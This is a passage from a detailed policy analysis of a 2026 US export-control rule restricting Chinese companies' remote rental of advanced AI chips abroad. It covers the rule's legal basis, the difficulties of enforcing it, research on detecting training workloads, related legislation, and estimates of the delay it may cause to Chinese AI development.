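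BIS's authority is strongest for new shipments, where the rule applies familiar end-use controls to data centres. BIS calls the rule "a logical extension of existing controls", which is a fair description of the shipment requirement.

The duty is harder to describe as a control on chips when the provider already has them. If a provider replaces a local customer with a Chinese one, it keeps the chips, and they still do the same kind of calculation. BIS has to treat the new customer as a change in the chips' end use or end user. A court might accept that, but the provider could reply that it has sold a service, which BIS itself said in 2009 was not subject to the EAR.

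The Remote Access Security Act would settle much of this argument. The House first passed it in 2024 and passed a new version in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, but the Senate has not passed it. The bill would broaden the export control law to cover remote access as well as exports and transfers. BIS could then require a licence for the access itself, without having to find a shipment or a change of use. ABC News reported that Mike Lawler, who introduced the bill, told Congress that the cloud gives China "a real tool to sidestep" the controls on physical chips.

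Explicit authority could also cover data centres inside the United States. The November rule applies to exports, shipments between foreign countries and transfers within them, and BIS's summary refers to "overseas data centers". The rule therefore doesn't cover a sale of chips from Nvidia to a data centre in Texas. A Chinese company that can no longer rent 5,000 H100s in Malaysia without BIS's involvement could apparently still rent them in Texas, subject to the older limits on weapons and military intelligence work. This gap may be less dangerous than the one the rule closed, because the US government can monitor American data centres more easily and can order them to cut off a customer.

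Chris McGuire told Shepardson and Freifeld that the annual defence bill released on 8 December 2026 would require the Commerce Department, rather than merely allow it, to impose licensing on remote access to AI chips. His short summary doesn't make clear whether the November rule would meet this requirement. BIS would have to write another rule if Congress wants the access itself to be licensed, but it may already have done enough if Congress only wants some licence to be required before Chinese companies can rent chips. Either way, the administration would find it harder to drop the licence requirement, because it can rewrite an interim rule on its own but needs Congress to change a law.

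### First reactions

The law firm Morrison Foerster quickly warned its clients that some of the changes were unexpected and that these would have major implications for a broad range of industries. It urged data centre operators, cloud providers, chip designers and foundries to check their contracts and customers promptly, and to consider raising concerns with BIS directly or through trade associations.

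John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule as "an important step" in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced* (2026). He said that America's most advanced chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". The committee had asked BIS earlier in the year to require licences for cloud access.

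Malaysia acted within days, but in response to a different measure, Washington's addition of Megaspeed and other companies to the Entity List. CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026) reports that the authorities advised data centre operators not to host seven blacklisted companies, lease them space or serve them. The advice could still affect Chinese customers who rent through intermediaries. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix had operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor. But the November rule requires checking the ultimate owner of every large customer, which is much harder than avoiding seven named companies.

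Beijing objected the day after BIS released the text. China's Commerce Ministry warned of unspecified countermeasures if the United States acted unilaterally, and Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said China would "do what is necessary" to protect its rights, EconoTimes reported.

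## Why limits on rented computing are hard to enforce

For most export controls, officials need to know what an item is, who is buying it and where it is going. To enforce the November 2026 rule on remote access, they also need to know who uses the chips after delivery and how much computing power that customer has. If a provider relies on the exemption for recommender systems, officials also need to know what the chips are calculating. Usually only the cloud provider can find this out, and it earns money from the rental.

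### Finding the real customer

A rental can pass through several companies. A developer in Beijing might hire an agent in Singapore, which buys capacity from a reseller in Malaysia, which rents it from the data centre's operator. The operator knows the reseller but may never have heard of the developer. The agent may belong to a shell company with no public record of its owners. Tan adds that virtual private networks can hide where a user is connecting from.

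Chinese customers have often rented through intermediaries. Shenzhen University did so for a single server, and Tencent reportedly did so in the Datasection deal. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* mentions a similar accusation about purchases, that the Chinese AI company SenseTime used intermediaries to buy banned components. The rentals were generally legal, so using an intermediary is not evidence of evasion, but the same channels could now hide a customer whose rental needs a licence. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule covers computing supplied "to or for" a Chinese company, so using an intermediary does not remove the licence requirement, but it does make it harder to prove that the provider or the chip supplier knew who the customer was.

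*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a study by Lennart Heim and several co-authors, compares the kinds of information a provider can use:

| Information | What it helps to establish | Do providers collect it? | Can a customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, payment details, internet address | Who the customer is | Yes | Much of it |
| Chips rented and hours used | How much computing the customer could have done | Yes | Hardly at all |
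| Power use and traffic between servers | Kind and amount of work | Yes | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| Activity inside each server | Kind and amount of work | Some do | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| Code and data | Exactly what the work is | No | Not applicable |

The details that identify a customer are among the easiest to falsify, but a provider can hardly be wrong about how many chips it has rented out.

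The size of the contracts makes it harder for customers to hide who they are. A rental needs a licence only if it exceeds the equivalent of about 757 H100s. Even at a cheap $2 per chip per hour, that many chips would cost about $13 million a year, and a provider can reasonably ask a customer spending that much for its financial accounts and the names of its owners. Heim and colleagues think identity checks are feasible because few customers rent enough chips to train a leading model. But they expect that identifying a rich customer determined to hide would require the methods banks use on risky clients, such as commissioning an intelligence report on the ultimate owner. They also warn that AI may make false business documents easier to produce.

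Better checks would not help with companies that fall outside the rule's headquarters test. If a start-up moved its headquarters from Beijing to Singapore and had no Chinese parent, the rule would not treat it as Chinese, even if its founders and most of its engineers stayed in Beijing.

### Orders divided to stay under the threshold

A customer who wants more computing power than the threshold allows could rent smaller amounts from several providers. Heim and colleagues compare this to "structuring", in which criminals break up a large bank transaction so that no part triggers a report. BIS adds together the computing power at linked data centres, but a provider in Malaysia cannot see what its customer rents from a competitor in Indonesia.

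The number of rentals needed depends on the size of the job. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, and three separate rentals of 757 chips would provide slightly more. ByteDance would have to split its planned installation of 36,000 B200s into 109 rentals of up to 333 chips each.

Heim and colleagues argue that splitting a very large training run among more than ten providers would be very difficult, because few providers have enough chips, and that hiding the arrangement would be even harder. But they were considering a threshold slightly above the largest models of the time, so each provider's share would have needed a huge cluster. Under BIS's much lower threshold, each share fits into fewer than 100 eight-chip servers, which many more companies can supply. Their argument is still convincing for the largest runs but much less so for a model of V3's size.

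Some work is easy to divide among sites. A company can run a copy of a finished chatbot at each one, and separate research teams can use separate clusters. Training one large model is harder to divide, because the chips normally exchange results after every step, and connections between distant sites are much slower than those inside a cluster. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo, in which each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the sites combine their changes. In their tests, this reduced communication about 500-fold.

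Training of this kind has progressed quickly, though from a low starting point. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) that the model reads. In November 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect finished INTELLECT-1, which has 10 billion parameters and read a trillion tokens on machines spread across three continents. That works out at about 6 × 10^22 operations. Covenant-72B, which another group trained over the internet and released in March 2026, has 72 billion parameters and read about 1.1 trillion tokens, for a total of about 4.8 × 10^23. DeepSeek's V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token and read 14.8 trillion tokens:

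6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

The largest of these internet-based runs has therefore used about a seventh of the computing that V3 needed, up from about a fiftieth 16 months earlier. V3 dates from December 2024, and the leading models of 2026 needed far more computing than it did.

Large companies can link distant data centres more effectively with dedicated connections. In November 2025 Microsoft announced that it was joining big data centres in Wisconsin and Atlanta with its own fibre to train models across both sites. If a provider did this abroad for a Chinese customer, BIS would probably treat the sites as linked and add up their computing power. It is less clear how the definition applies when a customer connects clusters rented from two unrelated companies, which may not know about each other.

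### Telling one kind of work from another

Cloud providers generally say they do not monitor what customers run, although Tan notes that they technically could. BIS avoids much of this problem by counting the computing power a customer can use, whatever it is for. The kind of work still matters if the provider claims the exemption for recommender systems, or if a licence limits what the customer may do. It also matters under the older restrictions on military intelligence and weapons work.

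Heim and Egan argued in 2023 that a provider can usually recognise training without reading any code. Heim and colleagues review research in which software sorted AI jobs by type of model with 95% accuracy, using technical readings from the servers. But the researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves, on only a few kinds of hardware, and nobody was trying to deceive them. Heim and colleagues also doubt that a 5% error rate would be acceptable if each error could mean reporting an innocent customer to the government.

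Researchers have since tested whether training can be detected when customers try to disguise it. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) took readings once a second from nine types of Nvidia chip, including power draw, temperature and memory use. They made 1,404 recordings of chips training models, running finished models (inference) and doing other computing such as video processing. Their software identified whether a chip was training a model with 98.2% accuracy.

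The researchers then spent five rounds inventing disguises and improving the detector. To see how it handled unfamiliar disguises, they left each of 20 families of disguise out of its training in turn and tested it on the missing one. Average accuracy was still about 92%, but it ranged from 43% to 87% on the most difficult disguises. Training a model is hard to hide completely because the model first has to produce an answer and then work backwards to adjust its parameters, which takes about twice as many operations as producing the answer. A disguise can spread out or mask the energy used by these extra operations, usually by slowing the work down, but cannot remove it.

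The software also mistook about 3% of the other work for training. If a provider checked 1,000 customers who weren't training models, it would wrongly flag about 30, so it would need a more careful second check before reporting anyone. The largest machines tested had eight chips, so the results may not carry over to clusters with thousands of chips.

A meter outside the chip can also identify the kind of work it is doing. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clipped a current probe to a single H200 and recorded its power draw ten million times a second. Their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy from five-second recordings, even for models it had not seen before. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) extends the idea to an entire data centre running one dominant job alongside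 smaller ones. That study uses simulated power data, so it is weaker evidence of what an inspector would find in a real data centre.

Whether these methods work depends on who controls the equipment. A customer who rents chips cannot easily change the readings that the provider takes, but the provider can. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that their method would work against a dishonest provider only if the chips had built-in tamper protection. That is a serious limitation when a provider depends on one Chinese customer for most of its revenue, as Nscale did on ByteDance.

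To enforce the exemption, BIS most needs to distinguish recommender systems from all other uses, but the three studies only separate training from inference. Recommenders also have to be trained, so detecting training would not show that ByteDance had broken the conditions. Some newer recommenders are built from the same kind of network as language models, which probably makes the two harder to tell apart by power use.

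*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that even the line between training and inference may stop being a reliable boundary as developers get better results by giving models extra computing power while they answer, and as methods of adapting finished models improve. In reinforcement learning, now a standard stage of training, a model makes many attempts at a task and developers use the results to adjust it. Most of the computing can go into the attempts, which are inference.

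### Chips already abroad, and providers with few American ties

BIS has the most power over a chip before it leaves the supplier. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies already use the equivalent of about a million H100s remotely. BIS cannot take those chips back, and can only require a licence for their continued use and punish providers that continue without one. Many customers in South-East Asia have contracts for five to seven years, so a provider that complied might have to give up income it expected into the 2030s.

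The threat of punishment works better on some providers than on others. The foreign direct product rule gives BIS legal authority over an Nvidia chip anywhere in the world, but it is hard to collect a fine from a company with no offices, staff or bank accounts in the United States. The main threat to such a company is losing access to new American chips, which may matter little if it was set up to serve a single customer and can close when the contract ends.

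BIS can put some pressure on these companies through their suppliers. The new control covers software and technology associated with the chips, so an American supplier that knows about an unlicensed rental may need a licence to send updates or technical help. The installed chips also lose value as faster ones come out, so the problem shrinks over several years, provided BIS stops new chips from reaching the same companies.

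### What host countries stand to lose

American officials cannot search a data centre in Johor without Malaysia's agreement, and Malaysia has good reasons to want the business. Tan expects the South-East Asian data-centre market to exceed $30 billion by 2030. Large American cloud providers are investing more than $21 billion in AI infrastructure in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and much of the region's new computing power will serve Chinese customers. The region's governments also object on principle to American rules for data centres in their countries.

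Even when a government is willing to help, its own laws may restrict it. Heim and colleagues note that the European Union's top court has twice struck down agreements on sending personal data to the United States. European privacy law also applies in Iceland and Norway, where ByteDance has leased capacity, and it could limit what a provider tells the US government about the people who own or work for a customer. Heim and colleagues suggest that the provider report to the government of the allied country where the customer is based, which would share some of the information with the United States. That would not help with customers based in China, so the host government would have to receive those reports.

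Malaysia advised data centres to avoid seven blacklisted companies, which suggests that host countries will cooperate with narrow requests. A duty to investigate every large Chinese customer would be a greater burden on these countries, with less benefit to them.

### BIS's staff and budget

Most solutions to these problems require people to read applications, trace owners and visit data centres. Tan cites assessments by the Government Accountability Office that BIS is already stretched thin enforcing its controls on hardware. The November rule adds licence applications for AI chips going to five more countries and for large Chinese rentals anywhere abroad. BIS has promised to review the rental applications case by case, which takes more work than simply refusing them.

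A Senate Appropriations Committee bill would give BIS $414.2 million for the 2027 fiscal year, according to the committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. That is more than twice the $191 million BIS received for 2024. But the bill, *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026), was still a committee draft on 12 November, six weeks into the fiscal year it would fund. Support for the agency has also been unsteady. Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire* describes an outcry from both parties over proposed cuts.

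The $414.2 million would have to cover all the agency's work, from machine tools to encryption software. It is about a sixth of what the hardware for ByteDance's planned Malaysian installation would cost. But few companies can build installations of that size, so BIS could achieve a lot by concentrating on a few dozen providers. Tan recommends something similar, with close scrutiny only for clusters large enough to train leading models. BIS instead chose a threshold low enough to include much smaller clusters, so it has more cases to handle.

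### Customer checks and the comparison with banks

BIS already expects "robust due diligence" from data centres. The know-your-customer proposal of January 2024 would have set out in more detail what American providers must check, but BIS never finished it. The Remote Access Security Act could lead to stricter checks. Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* tells companies to expect to verify customers and document individual transactions. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* also concludes that the bill would require more such checks, and calls the cloud "a path of least resistance" for companies that cannot buy the chips.

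Banks have done similar checks for decades. They must identify their customers, look for the people who ultimately own a company and investigate risky clients more thoroughly. A cloud provider's job is easier in some ways. It has far fewer customers large enough to matter, and their contracts last for months or years, whereas money can pass through a bank account in a day.

Cloud providers have no central agency to collect their reports and no common international standard, so a customer rejected by a careful provider can look for a less careful one. Banks have both. In the United States, they report cash transactions above $10,000 to the Treasury, which can notice when someone uses several banks, and splitting up a transaction to avoid the report is a crime. The Financial Action Task Force, an international body, sets common standards against money laundering, and countries that ignore them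 risk losing easy access to the American banking system.

Customer checks are the most useful remedy for hidden ownership, at least where the provider is honest. They do little about orders divided among several providers, since each provider may correctly identify the customer and still see only a small rental. They also do not help BIS with a provider that prefers not to know who its customers are. Tan warns that the cost of checking could push foreign data centres towards Chinese chips, although Chinese suppliers currently have few to export.

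### Reports, audits and penalties

Divided orders would be easier to detect if every provider had to report large rentals to one agency. The agency could add up a customer's rentals across providers if it knew which accounts belonged to the same owner. Providers would also have to report rentals well below the licence threshold of 12,000,000 TPP, or the agency would miss orders split to stay under it. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers share this information with one another in a form that protects customers' privacy, but note that this raises commercial and antitrust concerns.

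Enforcement is again weakest for foreign providers. BIS could make reporting a condition of each new chip licence, as it did for remote users of the H200. Chips going to a Malaysian company in Malaysia now need a licence whoever the company's customers are, so the condition would cover them. It would not cover providers with headquarters in the United States, which are exempt from the Malaysian requirement, or providers in countries where chips need no licence, unless the supplier knows of a large Chinese customer. It would also miss chips delivered before it took effect.

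Audits would show whether the reports were true. Tan proposes an audit when a customer uses more than a set amount of computing. An auditor could compare a provider's contracts with its electricity bills and billing records, which are much harder to fake than a customer's name. But an auditor sees a data centre only on the day of the visit, and in the alleged DeepSeek smuggling the chips were removed after the inspection. Frequent visits would require more staff and the host country's permission.

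BIS's threat of import restrictions and other penalties gives host governments a reason to cooperate that they would otherwise lack. Heim and colleagues discuss a related "club approach", in which a country gets advanced chips only if it supervises its cloud providers, much as access to American banking depends on following rules against money laundering. They warn that this could hurt the American chip industry and would work only while the United States and its allies stay ahead in chips.

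Import restrictions are harder to use because they would punish exporters of furniture or palm oil for what a cloud provider had done, and might provoke the government whose help BIS needs. They could also hurt US cloud companies, which have large investments in the same countries. New licence requirements for chips are a more believable threat, since BIS has just imposed them on five countries. However, penalizing a government doesn't help it find out who is behind a shell company or what a cluster is being used to compute.

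### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, is meant to stop smuggling by checking where AI chips are. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) lists it among the three chip measures in the defence bill released on 8 December 2026.

The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported AI chips. The mechanism would have to show reliably, as far as practicable, whether someone had illegally diverted a chip. The department could choose among several kinds, including inspections, statements from the companies involved and signals from the chip itself.

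The time a signal takes to travel to a chip and back limits how far away the chip can be, because nothing travels faster than light. In optical fibre, a signal covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so each millisecond of a round trip corresponds to at most 100 kilometres of distance. If a server in Singapore sends a request to a chip that is supposed to be across the strait in Johor, and a response that only that chip can produce arrives within 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 kilometres away. A response from Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, would take at least 38 milliseconds. A slow network can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not closer.

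The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Congressman Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia representatives had privately said the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when asked to confirm Foster's account.

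In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who reports having no legal experience, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections. If a company knows when the inspectors are coming, it can move chips out of sight or back into place, which is why nuclear inspectors rely on surprise. The wording allows the Commerce Department to make random visits but does not require them. Rehman also considers a year too long to wait, given the pace of AI development.

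Limits on rented computing are hard to enforce mainly because the chip is where it should be. A chip in Johor would pass every location check while a customer in Shanghai used it to train a model. The act would still help indirectly by giving BIS a more reliable record of how many chips each data centre holds. Auditors could compare that record with the provider's contracts, and cases like the 50,000 chips that Nvidia could not find at Megaspeed's sites would come to light sooner. The record would omit chips exported before the requirement took effect, unless their manufacturers could add the location check through a software update.

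## What the controls are expected to do to Chinese AI development

If the rule on remote access worked perfectly, Chinese companies could lose most of the roughly one million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk estimates they use abroad. The size of the setback would depend on how soon they could replace those chips at home and how much they could do with less compute.

### Chips made in China

Huawei accounts for about 80% of China's AI chip output, measured by computing power. Epoch AI expects it to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, while Nvidia makes about 5.9 million. The gap in computing power is much wider, because Huawei's best current chip, the Ascend 950, is about half as fast as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Huawei's 2026 output would equal about 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. Even at the high end of Epoch AI's uncertainty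 range, it would be only 6%.

The main obstacle is memory. AI chips generally rely on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which manufacturers build as stacks of memory chips. Epoch AI built its estimate from the memory that Huawei could obtain:

| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 |
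| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled foreign HBM | 80,000 |

The total matches a Wall Street Journal report of Huawei's plans. The split is less certain. Epoch AI calls its smuggling figures speculative because it inferred them from unusual jumps in two distributors' revenue.

Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in late 2024, before US controls on HBM took effect, and Epoch AI expects them to use up the last of these in 2026. Huawei will have to find new memory to replace the computing power of its 910Cs, which provide about 340,000 of this year's 880,000 H100-equivalents if each Ascend 950 counts as half an H100.

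Epoch AI uses a forecast that CXMT, China's largest memory maker, will devote 100,000 wafers a month to HBM in 2028, up from 5,000 at the end of 2025. If Huawei used only Chinese HBM, it would still make only about a million H100-equivalents that year, around 1% of Nvidia's output. This estimate is low because it leaves out smuggled memory and chips like the 950PR that don't use HBM. But even in Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for 2030, in which China has 18 times as much HBM capacity as at the end of 2026, Huawei makes only 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents. Nvidia should make several times that in 2028.

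Huawei's recent behaviour is consistent with this. In September it brought forward its plans for new chips but admitted that supply could not keep up with demand (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). In early December it asked prospective buyers of its coming Ascend 960DT to supply their own HBM (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei claims it has designed its way around HBM*). Huawei's researchers are due to present a conference paper in February on a custom memory stack. Its connection is twice as wide as that of HBM4, the newest standard type, but describing a design at a conference is some way from mass-producing it.

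Processor production is a looser limit for now. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, conservatively forecast that SMIC could process 60,000 advanced-node wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and that Huawei's AI chips would need at most 20,000 in its baseline case. Geopolitechs, citing the Financial Times, reports that Huawei has been building three factories whose combined capacity would exceed that of SMIC's comparable lines.

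The lack of better lithography machines mainly limits how good each chip can be. SMIC's best process fits about half as many transistors into a square millimetre as the TSMC process that Nvidia's newest chips use. Huawei could make its processors bigger, but a larger piece of silicon is more likely to contain a defect. Epoch AI calculates that if 70% of 137-square-millimetre phone processors worked, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre pieces of silicon would. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) projects that Huawei will remain about four years behind Nvidia until 2030.

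### China's total and the American developers

ChinaTalk counted 2.8 million H100-equivalents across all Chinese companies, including their foreign rentals and smuggled chips. About 1.8 million of these were inside China. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 1.7 million and Anthropic probably had more than a million, according to Epoch AI, so the two American developers together had about as much compute as all the Chinese companies. The comparison is rough because Epoch AI derived OpenAI's figure from the electrical capacity of its data centres, while ChinaTalk added up known projects and chip sales.

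The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported that the world's total AI compute had passed 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026. According to Epoch AI's count, which is based on customs data, 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 went to the United States.

The difference also shows in individual sites. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia holds about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, which bases its estimate on satellite images, cooling equipment and company disclosures. That is 7% of the compute at the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Even so, if all Horinger's chips worked on one training job at 40% of their rated 16-bit speed, they could perform 10^26 operations in about 36 days, more than any model had needed as of 2023. It is less clear whether Huawei's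 software could keep so many chips working together.

If Chinese companies lost access to computing power abroad, imported chips could replace part of it. In January 2026 Beijing approved purchases of more than 400,000 H200s by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, according to Tom's Hardware. If each H200 is counted as one H100-equivalent, these chips would have replaced about two-fifths of the computing power that ChinaTalk estimates Chinese companies use abroad. Few of them seem to have arrived before Nvidia stopped selling licensed H200s. If the US and Chinese governments revived those sales, the imports would undo a good part of what the limits on renting are meant to achieve.

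### Turning lost compute into lost time

Suppose a developer's compute grows g-fold each year, and it suddenly loses a share s of it. The developer returns to its old level once growth has multiplied what remains by 1/(1 − s). In years, this takes:

delay = ln(1/(1 − s)) ÷ ln(g)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. If the remaining compute keeps growing at the same rate, the developer stays behind its old path by this amount of time.

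For example, if compute grows 2.5-fold a year (g = 2.5), losing 30% of it would cause a delay of 4.7 months. Losing half would cause a delay of about nine months, which is how long compute takes to double at that rate.

Published estimates can replace some of these assumptions. For s, 1.03 million of 2.84 million H100-equivalents are abroad by ChinaTalk's figures, or 36%. Its range for foreign compute, 600,000 to 1.8 million, gives shares of about 25% to 50% if the compute inside China stays fixed. For g, Epoch AI finds that the computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, but a Chinese developer that can no longer rent abroad will not share fully in that growth.

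Chip production gives a rough estimate of how fast China's stock of AI chips is growing. If Huawei's 880,000 H100-equivalents are 80% of Chinese output in 2026, total output is about 1.1 million. Adding that to the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk counts as already in the country would increase the stock by about 60% in a year (g = 1.6). Some of the 1.1 million may already be in ChinaTalk's count, which would make growth slower.

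| Share of compute lost | Delay if g = 2.5 | Delay if g = 1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.7 months | 9.1 months |
| 36% | 5.8 months | 11.4 months |
| 50% | 9.1 months | 17.7 months |

A complete loss of foreign compute would therefore set the average Chinese developer back by six months to a year. This estimate depends at least as much on the growth rate as on the share of compute lost, and the growth rate is less certain.

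The estimate is too high because it omits several factors. The remote-access control does not cover smaller rentals, BIS may license larger ones, and some companies will evade the rule.

Other omissions make the formula's estimate too low. It assumes that a developer loses compute once and then grows as fast as before. But foreign data centres gave Chinese companies access to Nvidia's output, which is far larger than Huawei's, so losing them could also slow growth. If a developer's compute grew 2-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold, after three years it would have only about half the compute it would otherwise have had, even without any initial loss. The formula also counts an H100-equivalent of Huawei chips as equal to one of Nvidia's, although Nvidia's software usually gets more work out of the hardware.

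Individual companies would also differ widely from the average. A developer that owns all its chips and keeps them in China would lose nothing directly. One that rents 80% of its compute abroad would need 21 months to recover at g = 2.5, and would probably run short of money or staff first.

### What Chinese developers say about compute

Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, is one of the most exposed companies because it rents foreign compute for training. It expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses access to that compute entirely, according to unnamed people cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Its next major model, Kimi K4, would then arrive around mid-2027.

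This roughly matches the arithmetic, since a doubled interval would mean losing half of Moonshot's compute if compute alone set the pace of its work. But the forecast describes a complete cut-off, which the November rule does not impose, and it comes from people close to a company that would benefit from looser controls. Moonshot is also trying to avoid that outcome. The Next Web's *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (2026) says the company has stepped up efforts to rent compute in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. A large rental in Europe would also need a licence.

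Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026 but missed that date. One person told Reuters that the new rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. The November delay is poor evidence of the rule's effect, because the rule had been in force for only a week when the report appeared. The same person blamed the delay partly on American companies' efforts to stop others from copying their models.

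DeepSeek has been unusually open about its shortage of computing power. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the embargo on advanced chips. DeepSeek wrote in its technical report on V3.2, a model from December 2025, that the model knew less about the world than the leading closed models because it had been trained with less compute. This is better evidence than a complaint about policy because it explains a specific weakness in the company's own product.

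At a January 2026 conference, Alibaba's top AI scientist rated China's chances of leading in AI at 20% or less and said the compute shortage was limiting Alibaba's research. Serving existing customers took up most of the company's compute, he said, while OpenAI could devote a great deal to research on its next models.

### The gap between Chinese and American models

In January 2026 an Epoch AI analysis found that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. Epoch AI measured how long a Chinese model took to match a score that an American one had already achieved on an index combining many benchmarks.

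Reports from mid-2026 suggested that Chinese companies were catching up. Hsiao (2026), in *US AI restrictions face scrutiny as Chinese models gain ground*, described Zhipu as narrowing the gap in cybersecurity models, and Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, reported a narrower gap generally. Both were published before Z.AI's delays and the remote-access rule.

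Adding the formula's six to twelve months to the average gap of seven would leave Chinese models 13 to 19 months behind. That sum is probably too pessimistic for China, because the gap has stayed small despite a much larger shortage of compute. Companies with a fraction of OpenAI's chips have followed it by seven months, partly because a follower already knows which approaches worked and so needs fewer failed experiments, and partly because it can learn directly from the leader's models.

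A gap measured in months can also mislead. If American developers speed up, a Chinese model that is still seven months behind will be further behind in what it can do. And any comparison of released models leaves out those that developers keep for their own research.

### What could soften the loss

More efficient algorithms let a developer reach the same result with less compute. Suppose better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result threefold each year. Progress towards that result then comes from both more chips and better algorithms, so the formula's denominator becomes ln(g) + ln(3). With 36% of compute lost and g = 2.5, the delay shrinks from 5.8 months to 2.7.

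Scarcity of compute also gives Chinese companies a strong reason to look for methods that use less of it. On 23 November Z.AI released GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, and said a new design let it match models with two to three trillion. But American developers can use the same methods, especially when Chinese companies publish them, and run them on more chips. Efficiency gains therefore do more to help China reach a given capability sooner than to narrow its gap with the United States. Finding new methods also takes compute, because researchers have to test many ideas that fail.

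Distillation means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. In September 2026, Anthropic linked more than 23 million exchanges with its Claude models to Moonshot, according to The Next Web. At 5,000 tokens each, a high estimate, they would total about 115 billion tokens, less than 1% of the text used to train DeepSeek's V3. Distillation on this scale cannot replace the long first stage of training, which uses enormous amounts of ordinary text. It is most useful later, when a developer trains a model to reason or write code, because the model can learn from good worked answers instead of having to find them by trial and error.

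Distillation is becoming harder to use as a shortcut. A person familiar with Moonshot said that safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic had slowed the company's work, and that it had begun to use Google's and Meta's models instead. If Google and Meta also add safeguards, Chinese developers will need more compute for late-stage training just as foreign compute becomes harder to rent. Distillation also requires a better model to copy, so it can help a company stay close to the leader but not overtake it.

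Chinese chips can replace some of what companies lose, more easily for running finished models than for training new ones. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. It describes the software for Chinese chips as buggy, poorly documented and unstable, and expects developers to prefer training on Western chips for at least a few years.

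Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to be used in training. Z.AI has partly switched on a data centre with Chinese chips. Meituan, a delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether this is technically plausible. If the claim is accurate, the software problem no longer rules out large training runs on Chinese chips, though they may still cost more than on Nvidia's.

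A company can also move chips from serving users to training. Suppose it uses 60% of its compute to serve users and 40% for training, then loses 36% of the total. It can keep its training compute unchanged by cutting the compute for users by 60%, to 24% of the original total. Users would notice slower answers or tighter limits, and the company would lose income. China's six leading AI companies already earn only about a tenth of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined AI revenue, according to Epoch AI. A large company such as Tencent could cover a year of lost income from its other businesses, but a start-up would find it harder.

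### Whether controls speed up self-sufficiency

CSET warns that a ban on cloud access would push developers towards Chinese chips. Opponents argue more broadly that the controls gain the US a few years but create a competitor by sending customers and revenue to Chinese chipmakers.

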